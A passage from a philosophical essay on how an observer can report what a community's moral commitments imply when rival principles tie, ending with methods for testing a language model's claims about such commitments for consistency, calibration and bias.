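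The statement "s2 or not s2" is also empty, since every consistent system implies it. But some disjunctions tell us something about the community. *Supervaluationism* (Dorr 2005) gives the example of a patch on the border between red and pink. It is not clearly wrong to call the patch red, or to call it pink, but "the patch is either not red or not pink" is true. Loop and Hospital are related in the same way. The systems disagree about each case, but each system forbids at least one of the two acts, the diversion in Loop or the gas in Hospital. So the commitments imply that at least one of these acts is forbidden, but not which one.

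Someone who chooses a system case by case could approve both the diversion in Loop, which the redirection principle permits, and the gas in Hospital, which the use principle permits, although no acceptable system permits both. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about language. Supervaluation works only if we sharpen a vague word the same way throughout a sentence, whereas an ambiguous word can change senses within one, as "bank" can in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank."

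The report about Loop and Hospital can also mislead a listener into supposing that the community secretly forbids one act in particular. Supervaluationists have a similar difficulty with childhood. They have to say that there is a day on which a person stops being a child, because every way of making "child" precise sets such a day, and then add that they do not mean there is really a sharp threshold. An observer can avoid the problem by saying "every acceptable system forbids at least one of these acts, but they differ about which".

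Giving each verdict a degree of support equal to the share of systems that yield it can understate what all the systems have in common. Three of the four permit the diversion in s2, so that verdict would get 0.75. The usual rule in logics with degrees of truth gives an "or" statement the higher of its two parts' degrees. Two systems forbid the diversion in Loop and three forbid the gas in Hospital, so "at least one is forbidden" would get only 0.75, although it holds in all four. The degrees also depend on how we count systems. If we count the use principle and its outcome-based counterpart separately, the support for s2 rises to four fifths, although the two never yield different verdicts.

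If two observers have published opposite reports about the flood, one relying on the use principle and the other on accepted risk, each should withdraw the unqualified claim on learning that both systems are acceptable. They would have nothing to withdraw if one had relied on the use principle and the other on its counterpart. The encyclopedia uses spelling to draw this contrast. A professor who writes "judgment" can accept that "judgement" is also correct, but someone who calls a ferry seaworthy should become less confident on learning that it is a borderline case.

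### Conditional reports

An observer can say more by making the report conditional on the weights. Take the simpler case in which the members accept only the three judgments, and the only rivals are the system built on s4 and the system that keeps all three judgments as its principles. The observer can report that, given weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the community's commitments imply that the engineer must not open the floodgate. Given weights of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, they imply nothing about the flood.

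The two reports do not conflict, just as a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground. Finlay draws this comparison between moral claims and claims about motion. People once believed motion was absolute, but that did not make everything they said about moving objects false.

A good condition must include everything that could change the result. Freivogel uses the term "epistemic situation" for the available sentences and the arguments connecting them, the starting commitments, and the weights. The formulas stay the same throughout his simulations, but an observer should state them too, since squaring the penalties can change which system wins. Naming only the winning principle is not enough, because "Given the use principle, the engineer may open the gate" is equally true of a community that has never heard of the principle and would reject it.

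In conversation, people often leave the standard unstated. Finlay observes that speakers can do so when they share a standard and can easily tell which one they mean. An observer writing for people who all use the same weights could therefore leave the weights out of the report. But readers who use other weights would take the report to state a fact about the commitments alone.

A conditional report can be completely determinate, and an error theorist can accept it because it doesn't recommend the weights it mentions. For the same reason, it may disappoint someone who wants to know what to think about the flood, since they still have to decide which weights to use.

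Clarke-Doane's *Objectivity and Evaluation* begins with a similar question from geometry. Two straight lines cross a third, and the angles they make on one side of it add up to less than 180 degrees. Must the two lines meet? The question has an answer if it is about physical space. In pure mathematics, the lines must meet in Euclidean geometry but need not in hyperbolic geometry, and someone who knows both facts has nothing more to discover about the lines. Clarke-Doane argues that no facts, not even normative ones, settle the questions that matter most when people decide how to live. A complete list of conditional reports could likewise contain every fact about what the commitments imply, and the engineer would still have to decide what to do.

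Specifying the weights also does not separate systems that tie at every weighting. If all four systems in the table are candidates, attaching "given these weights" to the verdicts they share adds no information.

### How far a verdict survives changes in the weights

Someone who does not know the right weights can report the range of weights over which a verdict holds. In the simpler situation, the system built on s4 wins unless faithfulness counts more than four times as much as systematicity. If we plot every possible weighting as a point in a triangle, this system wins in 80% of the area.

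It would be a mistake to conclude that there is an 80% chance that the engineer must not open the gate. The figure describes a region of possible weights, and other equally natural ways of measuring that region give other figures:

- If we list the possible ratios of faithfulness to systematicity evenly from 0 to 10, the system built on s4 wins in 40% of the list.
- If the formulas do not square the penalties, it wins in 67% of the triangle.
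- If the observer adds the flood and Loop to the pool of sentences, it wins in 90%.

The members hold the same views throughout, so the observer should give the boundary at which the verdict changes as well as any percentage. For example, readers given the statement "The verdict holds unless loyalty to the starting commitments counts more than four times as much as systematicity" can see what they would have to believe to reject the verdict.

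A boundary is especially useful when evidence about the weights is partial. Suppose the observer estimates from past disputes that members count faithfulness one to three times as much as systematicity. The ban on opening the gate holds throughout that range, so the observer does not need the exact ratio. If the estimate were three to five times, the observer could not give a firm answer.

With enough evidence, the observer could also give a probability. If they were 70% confident that the community's own ratio is below four, they would be 70% confident that the commitments, weighted as the members weight them, imply that the engineer must not open the gate. This probability is about the community, so someone who thinks there are no moral facts could accept it and still give no credence to the claim that opening the gate is wrong.

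### Who decides which systems are acceptable

The shared verdicts depend on which systems count as acceptable, and "acceptable" is vague. Philosophers of language call this higher-order vagueness. Twilight lies between day and night, but exactly when twilight begins is also unclear. Similarly, some systems may be neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. Deciding which systems are acceptable also looks value-laden, because somebody has to say which weightings are defensible.

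The observer can show how much depends on the choice by starting with a short list of systems and extending it:

| Systems counted as acceptable | Which of the settled and flood verdicts they share |
|---|---|
| Use and redirection | s1, s2, s3, and the engineer may open the gate |
| The same, plus accepted risk | s1, s2, s3 |
| The same, plus s4 | s1, s3 |
| The same, plus "always save the greater number" | none |

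Adding a system to the list can remove shared verdicts but never create one. A verdict shared by every system on a long list is also shared by every system on any shorter list taken from it, so observers who disagree about where to stop adding systems may still agree about the verdict. Here, anyone who stops before the last row will agree about the judge and the man on the bridge.

A defensible description of this community has to give faithfulness some weight. The system built on "Always save the greater number" conflicts with three of the four starting commitments, so it loses to the other systems whenever faithfulness has any weight. If faithfulness has no weight, it ties for first place, but so would a system built on almost any single principle, whatever the members believe. The top-ranked systems could then have nothing to do with what the community accepts. This argument depends on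 the purpose of the description, not on any principle being morally better than another.

The purpose does not settle every border. People may disagree, for example, about whether accepted risk is too odd to count. The encyclopedia lists simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness as the usual tests for sharpening a vague word, and describes conservativeness as only one aim among many. These tests can conflict, as the weights do. Replacing the vague border with a zone of "borderline acceptable" systems does not help either, because that zone also needs borders.

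The observer can always name the systems. The statement "These four systems all forbid framing the innocent person" avoids the vague word "acceptable" and is precise enough to check. It becomes vague only if the observer adds that no other system deserves attention.

### When the systems share very little

The systems may share too few verdicts to guide anyone. This happens predictably when several claims conflict only as a group. In the mere addition paradox, each of the four repairs drops a different one of the four claims about populations, so no claim survives in all of them. The only shared verdict is that exactly one of the four claims is false. An observer of the valley's majority opinions about the weaver's debt is in the same position.

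Even a short list of shared verdicts can be useful. None of the four systems in the table requires the engineer to open the gate, so an engineer who leaves it shut violates none of them, while one who opens it violates two. This may matter a great deal to an engineer who only wants to avoid breaking the community's standards, but it will not satisfy one who wants to know whether to save the five people.

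A report like this cannot replace a decision, as the objection says, but any further verdicts would have to come from somewhere other than the commitments. Judges face the same pressure to give a verdict when they rule on a borderline case of, say, drunk driving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they cannot confess ignorance, so they have to assert more than they know, and irrelevant matters such as the weather can then influence them. A lottery would remove this kind of bias, according to the encyclopedia. It might be a fair way to decide about the gate, but its outcome would not show what the community was committed to.

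Hrafn Asgeirsson distinguishes whether a borderline case is drunk driving from whether it *should* count as drunk driving. A judge is no better than anyone else at answering the first question, but someone who knows what the legislature intended may still be better at answering the second. Similarly, an observer can report that the commitments leave the flood case open, and the members or their officials can then decide what the rule for floods should be.

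A community may also have good reasons to leave a question open. Supervaluationists point out that people often leave a word's meaning unsettled on purpose and fill it in as they learn more. If the valley has never had a flood, the community may prefer to wait to decide until it knows what floods are like. An observer who supplied a verdict would be attributing to the community a decision it had chosen not to make.

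### Open, or merely unknown

Perhaps one system is best and nobody can tell which. On the epistemic view of vagueness, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot locate. On this view, each person stops being a child on a particular day. Which day that is depends on how huge numbers of people use the word "child", and Williamson compares this to the way the weather in the distant future depends on countless small events.

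Williamson explains the ignorance with a margin for error. You can know that someone is a child today only if they will still be a child tomorrow, because otherwise you would be right only by luck. The same reasoning applies to the weights. Suppose the members really count faithfulness 3.9 times as much as systematicity, so the system built on s4 is just ahead. If observers can measure this ratio only to within one, they can know which system is ahead only when the ratio is below three or above five. At 3.9, they cannot know that the system built on s4 is ahead, even though it is.

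If one system is best but the observer cannot tell which, it would be false to report that the commitments leave the matter open. The observer should report that the evidence does not show which system is best. A hidden best system is easier to believe in than a hidden last day of childhood, because the members' habits of weighing their commitments may be stable yet very hard to measure. Many philosophers find it impossible to believe in hidden boundaries. Hartry Field, for example, denies that a rational person could fear having just passed the threshold into old age.

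The epistemic view does not show that every question about a community has an answer of this kind. Williamson holds that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. If nothing in the community favours accepted risk over the use principle, or the reverse, then "the commitments imply that opening the gate is permitted" and "the commitments imply that opening the gate is forbidden" are both false, because nothing makes either one true. Someone can therefore believe in sharp boundaries everywhere and agree that the commitments do not settle whether the gate may be opened in the flood.

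The observer still has to check whether anything favours one principle over the others. The encyclopedia distinguishes questions that one method cannot answer from questions that no method can. We may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but we can weigh and measure him. It is much less clear what could settle whether cutting off one of a two-headed man's heads decapitates him. People often conclude too soon that no method can answer a question. For example, "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable, but we can find the tail by locating the end of the rib cage.

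Before reporting that the flood case is open, an observer should look at the community's old disputes, the reasons people gave in them, and the words people use when they criticise each other. If this evidence fits all four systems equally well, "open" is a reasonable conclusion, though a later discovery could overturn it. For an observer who has only a questionnaire about trolleys, "not yet known" is more accurate.

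### Whether the principles have a fixed meaning

All these reports assume that the principles mean something definite. Saul Kripke described a problem for this assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your earlier answers fit both operations. Kripke argued, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about your past behaviour or your mind shows that you meant plus.

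This problem is more basic than the one about the invented word "zuse", because preferring familiar words does not help if their meaning is in doubt. If the members' word "use" has always meant zusing, then even a community that explicitly adopts the use principle has forbidden the engineer to open the gate.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine reached a similar conclusion about personal identity. In a story by John Locke, a prince and a cobbler wake up with each other's memories. "The same person" might mean having the same body or having the same memories, and past usage fits both meanings because no one's memories have ever moved to another body. According to the encyclopedia, Quine thought the right response to the question of which man is the prince is to shrug.

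No reply to Kripke's problem about rule-following has won general agreement. But the problem affects arithmetic and the rules of chess as much as morality, so it gives no special reason to distrust reports about moral commitments. Anyone who says that a rook may not move diagonally already assumes that rules can have a definite meaning.

The solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein also suits an observer of a community. We count someone as meaning plus if their answers agree with those of the people around them. In the valley, the observer would check whether the members independently apply "use" to new cases in the same way. If they do, the observer can report what the use principle implies "as the members apply the word". If half say the bystander in Loop uses the man and half say he does not, the principle has two sharpenings, and the observer should treat them as separate systems.

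### Ties among the laws of nature

The philosopher David Lewis's account of scientific laws faces the same problem. Many systems of true general statements could summarise parts of the history of the universe. Some are simple but contain little information, while others contain a great deal but are very complicated. For Lewis, the best system has the best combination of simplicity and strength, meaning how much information it contains, and a law of nature is a regularity that belongs to that system.

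*Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* (2025) lists the standard complaints that Lewis does not explain how to measure simplicity, how to balance it against strength, or what to say when two systems tie. His rule in *Counterfactuals* (1973) is the cautious report applied to physics, since a generalisation counts as a law only if it belongs to every system that achieves a best combination of simplicity and strength. In 1994 he hoped the difficulty would never arise, because "if nature is kind" one system will come first under any reasonable standards.

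Lewis's hope concerns robustness, and an observer can have the same hope about a community. It may be justified in some areas. If thousands of judgments about promises fit one short principle, that principle may rank first at every defensible weighting. The hope is not justified for the trolley cases, where four systems tie at every such weighting. Physicists also have far more data than three or four judgments, and they can usually gather more without altering what they study, whereas an observer who asks a community a new question may create the commitment that answers it.

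The observer is better off than Lewis in one respect. What a community's commitments imply already depends on facts about people, so if its members settle their disagreements by looking for simple rules, an observer can use their preference for simplicity without making the result any less factual. But it would be strange if the laws of nature depended on how much present-day physicists value simplicity, since there would presumably have been laws even if nobody had studied physics.

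### When a person's own standpoint leaves a question open

The American philosopher Sharon Street defends constructivism, the view that there are no normative facts beyond what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) ask whose standpoint is relevant when somebody says that Ann has a reason to buy a calculator. They consider Ann's own standpoint and that of people in general, and argue that the claim follows from neither. An observer who applies constructivism to a community also has to say whose standpoint is relevant, because the farmers' standpoint may imply something that the fishers' does not.

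A person's standpoint can have implications they do not notice. If you judge that you must get to Rome at once, and flying is the only way, you have a reason to fly even if you do not know it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) explains how Street deals with conflicts. A person may already have implicit views about how to trade one value against another. If not, the more fundamental judgment, the one that bears on more of the person's life, takes priority. Some conflicts may remain as real dilemmas, though Street suspects many apparent dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge.

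*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* discusses Street's example of someone who wants a bowl of chili that contains nuts, to which they are allergic. Their judgment that they should live a long and healthy life outweighs their judgment that they should eat the chili, because it supports many of their other judgments and is supported by them. The same test seems to favour s4 over s2, because s4 supports s1 and s3, while s2 supports neither. The members' greater confidence in s2 would not change this result. Someone who thinks confidence matters more will disagree, so an observer should also state that the result depends on this test.

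The same paper describes a conflict that the test cannot settle. You judge that you ought to have soup for lunch and not salad, and also that you ought to have salad and not soup. Neither judgment is deeper than the other. Street holds that people who contradict themselves so directly have not made genuine judgments, so neither "judgment" gives you a reason. You still judge that you ought to have lunch, and soup and salad are the only options, but it does not follow that you have a reason to choose soup or a reason to choose salad.

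The paper rejects filling the gap with a rule that people have a reason to take any *sufficient* means to their ends, because some sufficient means are terrible. It concludes that constructivism leaves you with no reason to choose either dish, even though both are tasty, filling and cheap. It considers this highly implausible.

The objection is serious for a theory of what people have reason to do, but much less serious for a description of their commitments. An observer can say that your judgments imply that you should eat something but do not settle what, without denying that the soup has something to recommend it. The same is true of another familiar objection to Street, that a perfectly consistent Caligula would have reasons to torture people. An observer can report what Caligula's values imply without agreeing that he has any reason to act on them.

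Some constructivists think that all standpoints have something in common. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity. If she is right, every acceptable system must respect the value of humanity, whichever community it describes. This requirement would probably exclude some systems, but it would not obviously settle the flood case, since defenders of the use, redirection and accepted-risk principles can each say that theirs is the one that respects people.

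Street also allows for radical choice, which a person makes for no reason at all. A community can do something similar when its commitments don't settle a question. If the members simply decide that engineers may open floodgates, they are making a new judgment, not discovering what they were already committed to. The next observer has to account for that judgment, and neither the accepted-risk principle nor s4 fits it.

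## Checking an AI's claim about what the commitments imply

An AI, such as a language model that has read the members' judgments, could be the observer who reports what a community's commitments imply. Suppose the members of the example community accept only their three judgments and ask an AI about Loop, the case in which the side track curves back towards the five. The AI answers that their commitments forbid diverting the trolley, because the bystander would be using the man on the side track. It adds that it is 95% certain.

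### What an AI could get right

An AI could do several parts of an observer's job better than a person, including working out what a list of commitments implies. There are about 3.5 billion ways to sort twenty cases as required, permitted or forbidden, and a computer can find which of them satisfy the commitments.

A solver, a program that tests whether formal sentences can all be true together, can also find hidden contradictions. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a language model to find moral dilemmas in classic novels and write each one in logical notation, as a description of the situation and two duties. When they ran a solver on the 185 dilemmas, it confirmed for 156 of them that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. We can trust a solver about as much as a calculator, but somebody still has to check that the notation captures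 what the duties mean.

An AI could also propose rival systems and work out which verdicts they share. People can check those verdicts without trusting the AI, by applying each principle to the cases themselves.

However, no amount of skill can produce a unique answer if the commitments do not fix one. A more capable AI might even report more open questions than a weaker one, because it would find more rivals. Its answer about Loop could be any of the following:

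- *An error.* The AI reports that the use principle permits the diversion. This is false, because the bystander needs the man's body to stop the trolley.
- *An arbitrary choice.* The AI picks the use principle, although nothing in the three judgments favours it over the redirection principle, and gives only its verdict.
- *An honest report of indeterminacy.* The AI reports that the use principle forbids the diversion, that the redirection and accepted-risk principles permit it, and that the judgments do not decide between them.

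An arbitrary choice may be harmless if someone just needs a decision. But if the AI presents that choice as what the commitments imply, it makes a false claim about the community. An AI could also make the opposite mistake and call a case open when every acceptable system agrees on it.

### How often principles leave a choice

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much a list of principles leaves to the judgment of the people or models that apply it. They used two collections of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. They had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, was favoured by each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty".

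In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so somebody has to rank the principles to settle the choice. In the rest, either the principles that applied all favoured the same answer, which settles the choice, or no principle favoured either answer, and the choice needs some other basis. Adding principles would leave fewer pairs without guidance but would probably create more conflicts.

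Even when the principles agreed on an answer, people had chosen the opposite one in 28.9% of cases in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh, because the annotators had not worked from this list of principles and may have had good reasons that it leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles. Its own choices went against the agreed verdict less than 1% of the time, but it had also decided which answer each principle favoured.

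*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi 2026) uses these results to support its argument that applying a principle takes a further judgment about which facts matter and how much. A label that marks one answer as better doesn't show that judgment, and neither does a bare verdict on Loop, so the members should ask the AI for its principle as well as its verdict.

They can then test the claim by changing the order and wording of the cases, withholding some settled judgments, asking for the strongest rival system, varying the weights, and comparing the AI's certainty with the spread of results.

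### Changing the order and wording

The easiest check is to ask again with the cases reordered and reworded. Each attempt should start a new conversation because, as Razeghi points out, a model's earlier answers can constrain its later ones. Suppose the AI says the commitments forbid the diversion in Loop after reading about the man on the bridge, but says they permit it after reading about the ordinary side track. The commitments are the same both times, so they cannot explain the difference.

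Language models often fail this check. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions in which people violated different moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. They used seven principles and six levels of severity, and presented every pair in both orders. A model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should also judge A worse than C, so that its choices form a ranking. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This test is strict because it counts even a swap between two neighbouring principles, but some changes were large. In one set of Grok's answers, reversing the order moved physical harm from the worst kind of violation to the second least bad.

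Averaging the answers does not solve the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But the averaged rankings did not match the choices in the individual sets. Similarly, the majority opinions about the weaver's debt formed a list that no group in the valley accepted.

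It helps to know how much an AI's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva 2026), four models judged 2,939 everyday disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same question three times) | Models disagreed with themselves in 4–13% of disputes |
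| Small details, such as the weather | 7.5% of verdicts changed |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% of verdicts changed |
| The format of the question | Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same in all three formats |

The small edits made no clear difference beyond the models' ordinary variation, but the other changes did. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous disputes, particularly those where nobody seemed to be at fault. Unstable answers may therefore mean that a case is open, although a confused model would also give them.

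Some changes should affect the verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features known to shift people's judgments, including how close the people in a story are to each other. If members of the community judge a trolley case differently when the man on the track is a relative, an AI that ignores this will describe them wrongly. So the observer has to find out which changes the members consider irrelevant.

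The highest reported rate of inconsistency, 78%, also needs care because it comes from only nine pairs of answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four scenarios, each with three prompts for each of three schools of ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared each model's answers in pairs. The share of pairs that contradicted each other ranged from 0 to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school. The highest share, 7 of 9 pairs, came from prompts that emphasised duty in a scenario about lying to a mother with dementia. Over the whole study, their figures add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

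Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts did not always contain the same question. One question was whether it was morally correct to lie to the mother, and another was whether it was morally correct to tell her the truth. Someone could easily accept both answers in the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through for this scenario. In one answer, moral correctness depends on motives and consequences, and in the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

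Passing the check does not show that an answer is right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue about their dilemmas, rewarding arguments that the model itself judged to be better. In ambiguous scenarios, the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided about as often as before with whoever was telling the story.

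An AI will pass this check perfectly if it always applies the same principle to Loop, whether that is the use principle or the redirection principle. Most of these studies also tested older, weaker models, and Wasson and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering, so today's rates may be lower.

### Withholding settled judgments

The next check is to hide some judgments the members have already made and see whether the AI can predict them from the rest. The observer should compare the AI's score with the score from always giving the most common answer. If the members forbid the act in 40 of 50 hidden cases, always answering "forbidden" will get 80% right.

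In the example community, the use, redirection and accepted-risk principles all pass the check no matter which judgment the observer hides, so the check cannot show which principle should decide Loop.

An AI can also reason sensibly and still make a wrong prediction. If the observer hides s2, the remaining judgments, s1 and s3, forbid framing an innocent person and pushing the man. Both fit s4, the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. Because s1 and s3 do not settle s2, an AI could reasonably rely on s4 and wrongly predict that the members forbid the ordinary diversion.

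Famous cases make poor tests. A language model has probably read many discussions of trolleys, so it could predict s2 by recalling what most people think. Hiding judgments that few outsiders know about is a better test, especially where the community disagrees with most people. If the members forbid diverting a trolley on feast days and the AI predicts that they permit it, the AI may be describing people in general.

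A good overall score can also hide a failure on the questions that matter most. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Like most people in earlier studies, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. But when the patients differed only in their number of dependants, some models disagreed with the majority, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. The models differed most from people on cases where people disagreed with each other. The observer should therefore score disputed and undisputed cases separately.

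### Asking for the strongest rival

The observer can then ask the AI for the best system that reaches the opposite verdict on Loop. For the example community, the AI might offer the redirection principle, which fits all three judgments but permits the diversion. If nothing else in the community's commitments counts against this principle, it refutes the claim that those commitments forbid the diversion. It does not show that the commitments permit the diversion, because the use principle still fits them equally well.

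If the AI cannot find a rival, that is much weaker evidence. It may have overlooked one, or it may not have tried very hard to undermine its own answer. The observer could ask a different AI that has not seen the original verdict to defend the opposite one.

An AI can also find a rival too easily. It could make up a word like "zuse" and use it to build a principle that fits every judgment and gives any desired verdict on Loop. The observer should hold the rival to the same standards as the original system, including any standard against contrived vocabulary.

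In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that language models could be good at comparing principles, constructing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments, because they have absorbed arguments from people in many social positions. But Neuman also warns that they may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". If the observer asks an AI to reconcile the use and redirection principles, it may write a sensible paragraph about balancing respect for persons against saving lives without saying what the bystander in Loop may do. The observer should therefore insist on a verdict from each system.

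### Varying the weights

An AI's verdict may depend on how much weight it gives to fit, simplicity and loyalty to the starting commitments. The observer should ask for its weights and formulas, then use an ordinary program to recalculate the scores with different weights. Asking the AI what it would conclude with different weights is less reliable, because it may just adjust its explanation.

In Loop, the three principles tie at every weighting, so the AI cannot defend its verdict by appealing to the right balance of simplicity and fit. In other cases, a verdict may stay the same at every weighting, but this shows only that it is robust against the systems the observer has included.

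An AI may also weigh principles differently from the way it describes. Buyl and colleagues show how to infer its ranking of principles from what it does. Whenever two principles favour different answers, the observer records which principle the AI follows. A formula like the one used to rate chess players then turns these results into a ranking.

The models' rankings were compared with the human annotators' rankings by counting the pairs of principles that appeared in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

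| Model | Pairs in opposite order, first collection | Pairs in opposite order, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The models' own priorities are therefore a poor substitute for the community's. But people's priorities can also depend on the question they are asked. In the second collection, the ranking based on which answers annotators chose as safer differed from the ranking based on their general preferences in 32% of pairs. An observer should use the same question to measure the members' priorities and the AI's.

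### Comparing certainty with the spread of results

The last check compares the AI's stated certainty with how much the results varied in the other checks. Asking an AI the same question repeatedly is not enough, as the kidney study shows. Dickerson and colleagues gave each model the same 14 choices 60 times. Across these choices, 17.3% of people's answers differed from the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Training on a small number of human decisions made them express it more often, but they still did not match people's uncertainty.

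The 17.3% in this comparison mostly reflects disagreement between people, and one person might well give the same answer 60 times. A model that always picks the majority's choice could also be predicting the majority correctly. But its consistency doesn't show how divided the people are, and anyone who treated its answers as representing the whole community would miss the minority.

An AI could also forbid the diversion in Loop every time, although two of the three principles that fit the judgments permit it. Confident wording is no better than consistency as evidence that the commitments imply an answer. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model, its share of indirect or hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, but its moral judgment did not improve.

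If the commitments leave Loop open, the AI would also be wrong to say there is a 50% chance that they forbid the diversion. It should be confident that they imply neither verdict. Because it could have missed some evidence, it might give a probability of 90% to "open" and 5% each to "they forbid it" and "they permit it".

The AI therefore needs the option of answering "open", and preferably the freedom to answer in its own words. Razeghi notes that tests with a fixed set of answers cannot show how often a model would ask a question, qualify its verdict or refuse to give one. But the AI may use "open" too often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their original model four examples to imitate instead of training it. This reduced order flips to 2.1%, but the model called 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, up from 5. An observer should include cases like s1 to check that the AI still gives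 a verdict when the commitments settle the matter.

After these checks, the AI's original claim about Loop looks like an arbitrary choice. The claim could still be right if the AI had other evidence, for example that members have condemned using people in many disputes over work and trade. But then the AI should present that evidence, because the three judgments do not support 95% certainty.

### Using reflective equilibrium to train AI

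Checking finished claims takes a lot of work, so it would be better to train AI systems to reason well about commitments. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes reflective equilibrium as a guide for this training and argues that developers already follow something like it. In this comparison, the text a model learns from contains unfiltered moral opinions, human ratings of its answers resemble considered judgments, its behaviour corresponds to principles, and written guidelines supply background theories. Developers then look for prompts that make the model behave badly and use the failures to correct it.

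Brophy's main criticism is that developers change a model's behaviour to fit its written constitution but rarely do the reverse. In reflective equilibrium, a convincing case can also change the principles. He suggests making constitutions open to revision and consulting a wider range of people about them.

Brophy accepts that several equilibria may be equally coherent, and thinks this could be a virtue because it leaves room for reasonable disagreement. He says people can compare equilibria by their scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence. These standards can rule out weak candidates, but they can also conflict or leave a tie, as they do in Loop. Brophy wants a model to respect its constraints reliably, but he does not aim to make its every answer predictable. A model could do this while reliably applying one of several acceptable systems, so its reliability does not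 show that the commitments support only its verdict.

One of his suggestions is that developers set up several models with different moral outlooks and have them deliberate, recording where they agree and where they differ on principle. This could help an observer list the rival systems and the verdicts they share, provided that nobody forces the models to agree.

### Coherence optimization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical theory of how language models can improve without anyone supplying correct answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers by how probable the answers are together, according to a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. For answers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, coherence is

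log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ given all the earlier answers).

In one of their examples, a model has to name a sauce for burgers and a sauce for chips. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips. For burgers alone, mustard is more probable than mayonnaise, at 0.35 to 0.3. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a score of log₂ 0.3, or about −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

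Comparing every combination of answers to many questions would take far too long. The method therefore starts with one set of answers, picks a question at random, and draws a new answer to it in light of all the others. It repeats this many times, favouring more probable answers. Qiu and colleagues show that some existing methods, such as debate between two copies of a model, work this way.

When the method was tested on school mathematics, a small model's average accuracy on sets of 100 problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. On problems outside those sets, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. This is good evidence that making answers fit together can make them more accurate when each question has a correct answer.

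In ethics, two or more sets of answers may tie for most coherent. Suppose a model is given the three judgments and asked about Loop together with the hospital case, where making a gas saves five patients but its fumes kill a sixth. The use principle forbids the diversion in Loop and permits the gas, while the redirection and accepted-risk principles do the reverse. Suppose the model assigns each of these combinations a probability of 0.4, and assigns 0.1 each to permitting both acts and forbidding both. The method tends not to pick the last two combinations, which none of the three principles supports. But the other two both score log₂ 0.4, or about −1.32, so in the limit the method picks between them at random.

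If the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.39 instead, there is a single winner, but the difference may come from the model's training text and have nothing to do with the community. Qiu and colleagues define coherence relative to a starting model, so two models can give different winners for the same commitments. They also prove that a starting model closer to the source of the correct answers gives a better worst-case guarantee of accuracy. That guarantee helps only if there is a correct answer, and the commitments may not supply one in Loop.

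An observer could still use the method to look for rivals by running it many times from different starting points and keeping every set of answers that scores well, instead of only the best one. In early runs by Qiu and colleagues, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range. The observer would have to watch for this, because it would make it look as if there were no rivals.

### When the report changes the community

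An AI that tells people what they are committed to may change their commitments. Nokhiz and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, who found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice still shifted the judgments of people who read it, who underestimated its influence.

Suppose the AI announces that the community's commitments forbid the diversion in Loop. Most members have never thought about the case, and many accept what they hear. In a survey a month later, a large majority opposes the diversion. This seems to confirm the announcement, but if the AI had announced the opposite, the survey might have seemed to confirm that too.

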